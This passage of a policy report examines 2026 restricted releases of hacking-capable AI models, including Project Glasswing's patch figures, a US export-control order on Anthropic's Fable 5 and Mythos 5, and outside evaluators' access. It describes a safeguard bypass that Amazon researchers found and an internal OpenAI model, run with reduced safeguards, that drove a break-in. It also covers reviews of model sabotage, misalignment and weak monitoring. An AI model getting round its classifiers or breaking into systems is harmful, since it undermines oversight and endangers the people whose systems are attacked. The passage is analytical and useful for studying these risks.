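| 217 | Open-source projects | Ledger entries marked as fixed |
| 4,866 | Open-source projects | Ledger entries reported but not marked as fixed |

The ledger leaves out the flaws that partners find in their own products. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that Microsoft or Cisco can find and quietly patch a flaw without it appearing there. Dividing 217 by 10,000 therefore wouldn't show what share of the flaws have been fixed. The partners may have fixed nearly everything they found or very little of it, and only they and perhaps Anthropic know.

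Outsiders can check some of the open-source record. Before it reveals a flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full report. Any edit to the report would change the code, so readers can later confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten it. Outsiders have no equivalent check for the partners' 10,000 flaws.

The number of flaws also overstates their importance. Garrity found that in ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Anthropic's "true positive" rate of 94.2% is the share that reviewers confirmed as real. It includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The maintainers of curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports from a later Anthropic scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities.

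### People were the bottleneck

The slowest steps all depended on human work. Anthropic has hired six security firms to check its models' findings and is funding an effort to help open-source maintainers deal with reports. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-assisted reports and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. It has published no figures on how quickly these reports lead to repairs.

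Companies fixing their own code have been much faster than open-source maintainers. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, had helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws by then. Anthropic attributed the gap to companies controlling the software they were repairing, while open-source fixes usually depended on volunteers and a slower reporting process. OpenAI said in April that its security tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws.

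These figures suggest that a defender with a public model and staff to write patches can be better protected than one with early access to Mythos Preview but no such staff. They don't show that the public model was better, because the customers chose which flaws to fix and Anthropic gave no breakdown by severity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in October, still describes human checking as the bottleneck. By then, Anthropic's models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000.

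A patch protects only users who have installed it. Landolt and colleagues assume that users install a patch at a steady rate over 63 days, the same length as Anthropic's window. On that assumption, two-thirds of users would have installed a patch by 9 June if it was released three weeks into the window, but only 29% if it was released on 22 May.

### The odds of a head start

Commey's head-start formula gives a rough idea of what 63 days could achieve. At the paper's illustrative rates, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5 a year) and attackers just over a year (λ = 0.95). The window lasts 63/365 = 0.173 years, so the chance that defenders finish before both the attackers and the public release is:

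**2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 0.173)) ≈ 0.33**

Defenders therefore have about a one-in-three chance of finishing first. There is a 12% chance that attackers find a substitute first, and a 55% chance that neither side finishes before the window closes.

The result depends on when the window closed. Fable 5's safeguards may have kept its hacking skills from most attackers after 9 June, in which case the window could have lasted until around 28 August, when Z.ai planned to publish the weights of the similarly capable GLM-5.3. The table's last row uses the window that, in Landolt and colleagues' model, was preferable for two flaws.

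| Window | Days | Defenders first | Attackers first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April to Fable 5 | 63 | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| 7 April to GLM-5.3's planned release | 143 | 54% | 20% | 26% |
| Landolt and colleagues' window | 168 | 58% | 22% | 20% |

The organisations that joined on 2 June had at most a week before Fable 5 came out. At the same rates, their chance of finishing in that time was about 5%. They included many of the power, water and health-care organisations, which may also need longer than a software company to install updates safely.

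The formula probably overstates defenders' progress over short periods. It uses constant rates, so some defenders finish on the first day, but even a quick defender needs time to test and distribute a patch. The rate assumed for attackers may also be too low. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived in about three months, and although it came from only one company, attackers need only one set of weights.

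Commey lists six things that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute;
- how long excluded defenders need, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection comes from involving more defenders, and whether a model makes attack or defence cheaper;
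- how often safeguards block legitimate defenders, and how long it takes to get an exception.

Anthropic and its partners could help measure the third. They know when each organisation got access and when it released its patches, and some partners can see how quickly customers install them. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches and support for organisations that can't manage alone. If Anthropic had done so, outsiders could have judged whether the partners were ready on 9 June.

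### Were there fewer attacks?

There is no sign of a surge in successful attacks during the window. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded flaws rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited was not growing year over year. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

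This could mean that the head start worked, but there are other possible explanations. Attackers may have had enough old flaws to exploit without looking for new ones, or they may have used new ones without anyone noticing. The half-year figures also include more than three months before the window opened and three weeks after it closed. A better test would compare attacks on software that partners had scanned with attacks on similar unscanned software, before and after Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 became available.

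The public release of GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI notes that sceptics cited the lack of a catastrophe after that launch as a reason not to worry about Mythos. But GPT-5.5 was considerably worse than Mythos Preview at developing exploits and came with safeguards, so its launch couldn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards.

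Partners also used the model for kinds of protection that counts of flaws don't measure. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account. This is a benefit of early access, but one case from the developer can't show how common such benefits were.

Restricting a model's release also doesn't control how its developer uses it. OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face found that the main driver was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI had been running the model with reduced safeguards to test its hacking ability.

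### From a window to permanent tiers

Anthropic continued to give different users different levels of access after June, although a US government order soon suspended access to both Fable 5 and its counterpart, Mythos 5. Its Cyber Verification Program already let security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged this programme with Project Glasswing in October to create three tiers of access. The next day it launched a free, opt-in scanning service for open-source projects, so maintainers could benefit from its strongest models without direct access to them.

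Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, keeping the two names. The public can now use Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both much newer than the models the two companies restricted in April.

Tiered access lets approved defenders keep an advantage after a model becomes public, because they can use it for work that its safeguards block for others. The advantage lasts until attackers get round those safeguards, obtain an approved account or find an open model that is good enough.

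## What happened when the US government began to shape releases?

Until June 2026, American developers largely decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. That month the US government set up a voluntary review of advanced models, ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models, and asked OpenAI to launch its next models to a small group first. The public regained access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after 19 days and first got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after 13. By then, the government had shown that it could get a hosted model shut down worldwide within hours.

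### A voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several departments 60 days to design a framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
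- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of hacking ability.

The 30 days of government access come before a model's release to partners, so the public may wait much longer. Some summaries, such as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, describe this as a review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October. The government could have it from 1 September. If the partners then had it to themselves for 63 days, as Project Glasswing's members did with Mythos Preview, the public would get it on 3 December.

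Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The broader order would have given the government 90 days.

The final order expressly doesn't authorise requiring developers to get a government permit before releasing a model. Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed that requirement through the order, because it doesn't invoke a statute that would allow it. OpenAI agreed within days to take part, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

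### The order to Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a law that does bind companies. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

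According to Lawfare, Commerce can impose such a requirement on a single company immediately, without inviting public comment, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. It had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a permit when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public evidence partly supports that concern, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

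It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that using cloud software remotely wasn't an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have it.

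Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access is almost as good as possession. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a problem with this argument, based on the rules for ordinary software. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. Sharing object code, the version a computer runs, does not, even though an expert can laboriously recover source code from it.

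Another theory is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build a controlled item. That would avoid the problem of access, since the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers, and didn't identify any controlled items the models could help build.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether the order was lawful.

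### How serious was the flaw?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

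Accounts of the problem differ. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a bypass that unlocked unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known.

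Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, this bypass added almost no risk, because an attacker could have used an older model without bypassing anything.

However, the developer ran these tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon researchers had got the model to do. The government might reasonably have worried that the same trick, or a similar one, would unlock more. Anthropic says that only the most skilled human experts can match the unprotected model at finding and exploiting flaws. It replied that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses.

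Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. A member of Congress asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reports. He said assessing models was the job of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

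According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is compatible with Commerce's security concern if Commerce was worried about what the model could do without safeguards. But Lutnick's letter didn't explain the concern in detail, so the public knows about the flaw mainly from Anthropic, which had to fix it.

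### How the models came back

| Model | Restricted from | First users allowed | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June, for everyone | 26 June, about 100 US companies and federal agencies | Not planned |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June, for everyone | No partial reopening | 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, at launch | 26 June, about 20 organisations | 9 July |

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The letter removed the Mythos 5 permit requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of Glasswing's members, including those abroad.

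Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day, though customers using it through other companies' clouds waited longer. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests during ordinary programming more often.

Alongside the reopening, Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious bypasses. The timing suggests these promises helped get the order lifted, though Anthropic did not describe them as conditions for lifting it.

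Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would rate each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could learn the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have made the June dispute more specific.

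### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without any public legal order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before launch. At the government's request, it then started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI didn't name the partners publicly, but *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at around 20 and describes them as government-approved.

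OpenAI cooperated but didn't believe this process "should become the long-term default". It objected that the limits kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits as the best way to get a wider release within weeks, while the government worked out a repeatable process.

The government's request may not explain the whole delay. OpenAI also wrote that its tests couldn't cover every way people might use the model, and that it wanted to learn during the preview whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, both ordinary reasons for a staged release. Still, Quartz (2026) reports that the general launch on 9 July came after the administration approved it, in a process that involved Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary. OpenAI apparently waited for this approval even though no published rule required it.

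| | Voluntary review | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order that invokes no statute | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | None announced |
| When it applies | Before release to partners | Three days after launch | At launch |
| What the government wants | Early access to the model | A permit for each foreign user | A small first group of customers |
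| If the company refuses | No penalty in the order | Fines or prosecution | No stated penalty |

A company can in principle decline a review, but it has to obey an export-control order unless a court blocks it. The order makes the review harder to decline in practice. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

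For this reason, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June, after the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Both are right that companies are under pressure to comply, but the government's legal power to carry out the threat is uncertain, and a company willing to go to court might be able to refuse.

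### Who lost access, and did they switch?

The order to Anthropic was meant to block foreigners, but it also cut off Americans. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though those people had had only three days to start relying on it. Vercel, which passes requests from other companies' software to AI models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and couldn't tell them when it would return, according to Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

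Critics quoted by Gizmodo pointed out that American security professionals also lost access to the models. Members of Project Glasswing went at least two weeks without Mythos 5. They may have been able to keep using the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order didn't affect its other models.

Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which both stayed available. There is little evidence of how many did, or whether they came back. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American limits could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad, but this was a prediction. Demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity in July, but by then Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both open to the public, and people had other reasons to want a good new model. Companies like Vercel could provide better evidence, because they can see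 which models their customers used before, during and after the suspension.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of goods that officials can track. A hosted model has a similar chokepoint because every request goes through servers that the developer controls or can cut off, which is why Anthropic could comply by midnight.

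The order would have been useless against published weights. Reddie notes that export restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models because nobody can contain them after publication. The government therefore has the most power over the releases that are easiest to reverse. If developers see hosting as a legal risk, some may prefer to publish the weights, which would leave the government with less control.

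### Allies cut off overnight

The British defence think tank RUSI argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the suspension showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight if the United States wished. Some allies had particular reason to be annoyed. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Organisations from more than 15 countries had joined Project Glasswing only ten days before the order.

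Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised concerns about depending on so few AI suppliers, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which cites the Associated Press. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France a few days after the order. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

RUSI expects other countries to put more effort into their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Some of these projects began before June, so the suspension can't have caused them, but it gave their supporters a good argument. A foreign government can't switch off an open-weight model, although the model may be months behind the best hosted one.

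### A review with secret rules

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The participants include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website.

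The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing could stop allied bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute from testing American models before launch.

The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on them and attackers might learn from them. This doesn't justify hiding the timetable, the list of participants or the procedure for choosing trusted partners. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government kept to its 30 days for a later model such as Claude Fable 5.2, or whether its tests changed anything about the launch.

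Secret rules also favour the companies that know them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a test it has never seen, or easily tell investors how long a review might delay its product.

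Some also doubt whether the government has enough people to do the work. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* describes the testing agency as fragile and notes that its head resigned after three months. The national cyber director has also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

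### Putting review into law

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When Fable 5 returned, the company asked for rules that applied equally to all frontier developers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, also complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

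In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

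Amodei's plan would go well beyond the June review. The executive order focuses on hacking ability and applies once a developer is nearly ready to share a finished model. His plan would also apply during training and to the developer's own use of its model, so it could reduce risks that exist even if nobody outside the company ever gets access. The waiting period alone wouldn't necessarily delay a public launch.

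Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that companies have shaped rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The charge is plausible, because a company like Anthropic already has safety staff, outside evaluators and contacts in government, while a newcomer would have to pay for these before earning much. A law that covered only the most capable models would exempt most small developers, but it would still apply to one that was about to catch up with the leading companies.

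The waiting period would also place some of the burden on Anthropic by slowing its own research. The existing system is open to the same charge, because its rules are unpublished and the largest companies have read them but many of their competitors haven't. A statute with public criteria and deadlines would at least let newcomers find out what they had to do.

Commerce could make a smaller change without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish them as an export-control category, so every developer would know in advance which models need a permit. This would replace private letters with a common rule, but it wouldn't settle whether using a hosted model is an export. The Remote Access Security Act could settle that by giving Commerce the power it claimed in June, though the bill wouldn't by itself require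 a review before release.

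## Who can contest a release decision?

The US government changed two companies' release plans in June 2026, but most people who disagree with such a plan have no comparable power. They usually complain either that a developer released a model too soon and put others at risk, or that it withheld a model without good reason, for instance from a small software company that wanted to look for flaws in its own product.

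Someone who thinks a release is premature has to show that the model is dangerous, while a user who was denied access has to show that it is safe enough to share or that attackers can already get something just as good. Both have little time, because an objection to publishing weights has to succeed before they are published, and early access does little for a defender who gets it only a week before everyone else.

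### Four decisions, five checks

The table applies the five checks of contestability to four well-known cases.

| Check | GPT-2 (2019) | LLaMA (2023) | Mythos Preview (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Yes, at each stage | Brief | Yes, but no measurable condition for ending the restriction | Yes from OpenAI, none from the government |
| Testable evidence | Partly, using the smaller versions | Yes, for anyone with the weights | Mostly for approved users | Mostly for approved users until 9 July |
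| Independent access | Four research institutions | Approved researchers | The UK's AI Security Institute | An outside evaluator and the US government |
| Route of appeal | None published | None published | None published | None published |
| Reversible | Until OpenAI published each size | Not after the leak | Yes | Yes |

LLaMA does best on testing, but largely because Meta lost control of the model. GPT-5.6 is the most confusing case for anyone who wanted to object, because a company seeking access in June couldn't tell whether it had to persuade OpenAI or the government.

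With no formal way to appeal release decisions, people have contested them by other means. Some built copies of GPT-2, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the original. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta questioning how it had assessed the risks of LLaMA. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 to a much wider public. RUSI reports that after the order against Fable 5, a group of technology and security leaders drafted a letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and commit to an open and scientific process. Commerce lifted the controls by the end of the month, but there is no public evidence that the letter was the reason.

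### Why restricted models are hard to argue about

Restricting access to a model can make it harder to contest the reason for the restriction. Suppose a developer announces that its model, Heron, is too good at hacking to release. The best way to check would be to try Heron on real software, but only approved users can do that. The developer can answer other critics by saying they have never used the model. Approved users who doubt the claim may be barred from saying so by a confidentiality agreement, and they may not want to risk losing access.

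A developer that withholds evidence of a model's dangers may still be telling the truth about them. The most convincing evidence that a model can break into computers is a working attack, and publishing one would help attackers. People who think a release is premature also have trouble proving their case, because the developer's records of failed safeguards and strange behaviour are confidential too.

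A developer can publish part of the evidence, show more to vetted evaluators, and promise to reveal the rest by a certain date, rather than publish everything or nothing. Developers have tried all of these, with mixed results.

### What developers disclose

Developers usually describe their tests of a new model in a system card, a document they publish at launch. Readers can learn what the developer tested and how well the model did, but rarely what result would have stopped the release.

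*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was about 41, compared with 58 a year earlier. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

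Seven of the 13 companies disclosed the stages in which they release a model. Knowing the stages helps an outsider work out when to object, but not which objections would succeed. Companies often gave too little detail about their tests for anyone to repeat them, and only some let third parties assess a model before launch.

Publishing weights doesn't necessarily make a developer more open about its decisions. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 in the index. Outsiders can test their models without learning why the companies thought them safe to release.

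State laws now require some disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers that deploy a new frontier model must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The law also protects employees who report certain serious dangers.

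SB 53 gives the public better information but hardly any power to contest a release. A developer can publish the summary at the moment of launch, which leaves no time to object. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer also has to explain the risks of a model it deploys, but doesn't have to justify refusing someone access.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to make similar disclosures and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and will create a state office to oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given the state a direct way to challenge a premature release, but the governor's amendments removed it.

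There is no clear public case of a system card, an index score or either state law changing who got a model or when. These measures may still have had an effect in private, since a developer that has to describe its tests has a reason to run better ones.

### What outside evaluators may see

Evaluators can examine evidence that a developer won't publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has done this for several companies. It accepts no payment for the work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

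METR's early access was often limited. Before Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 difficult software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

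METR's evaluations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are each dated the day the developer first offered the model to users. A developer might act on an evaluator's warning before then, but the public can't use a report to contest a launch that has already happened.

In October 2026, METR published a broader review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

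The review depended entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR could judge the argument better than the facts behind it. But the report included examples missing from the public version, and these made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

METR had much greater access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had said publicly in August that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

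METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Developers use such thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions. METR published the review in November, almost four months after 15 July.

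Readers still can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss and to say whether its findings depended on them, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

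Evaluators can also review redactions. METR read an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed five redactions and the reasons for them. This safeguard takes little effort and is useful because it lets someone other than the developer consider whether information needs to be secret, without making it public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

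On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

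A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has a particular subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and plans to test the monitoring of its models.
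- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, in a pilot that Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says will last six weeks.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

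In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

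If Apollo is right, even an evaluation that found no problem would provide little reassurance, because a problem could easily be in another part of the training or in another model. But the public heard about the dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Without that right, Apollo might have had to choose between staying silent and leaving.

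| Assessment | What the evaluators see | What the company may do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto or redact any part |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Models, records and staff within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

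Greater access can also make evaluators more dependent on the company. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge both the evaluators and the developer. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was careful or too friendly to the company. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, also thinks the science of these risks is too immature for evaluators to simply certify that a company is safe.

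Hugging Face's Irene Solaiman says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests are particularly valuable for a restricted model because another laboratory can run them once the restriction ends.

Independent reviews have changed what companies write. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But there is no clear public case of these evaluators changing who could use a model or when. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier note, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

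In September, OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that researchers had raised. It had planned to release the model in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), a machine-compiled comparison of news coverage. This shows that evidence can stop a release, but OpenAI made the decision itself, about a model the public had never used.

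The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are also much better placed to support a complaint that a release is unsafe than a complaint that access is too restricted. They mostly study whether a model is dangerous or its safeguards are weak. None of them is responsible for judging whether Anthropic was right to exclude a particular security researcher from Mythos Preview, or whether OpenAI could have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone a week earlier.

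### Promises with a date

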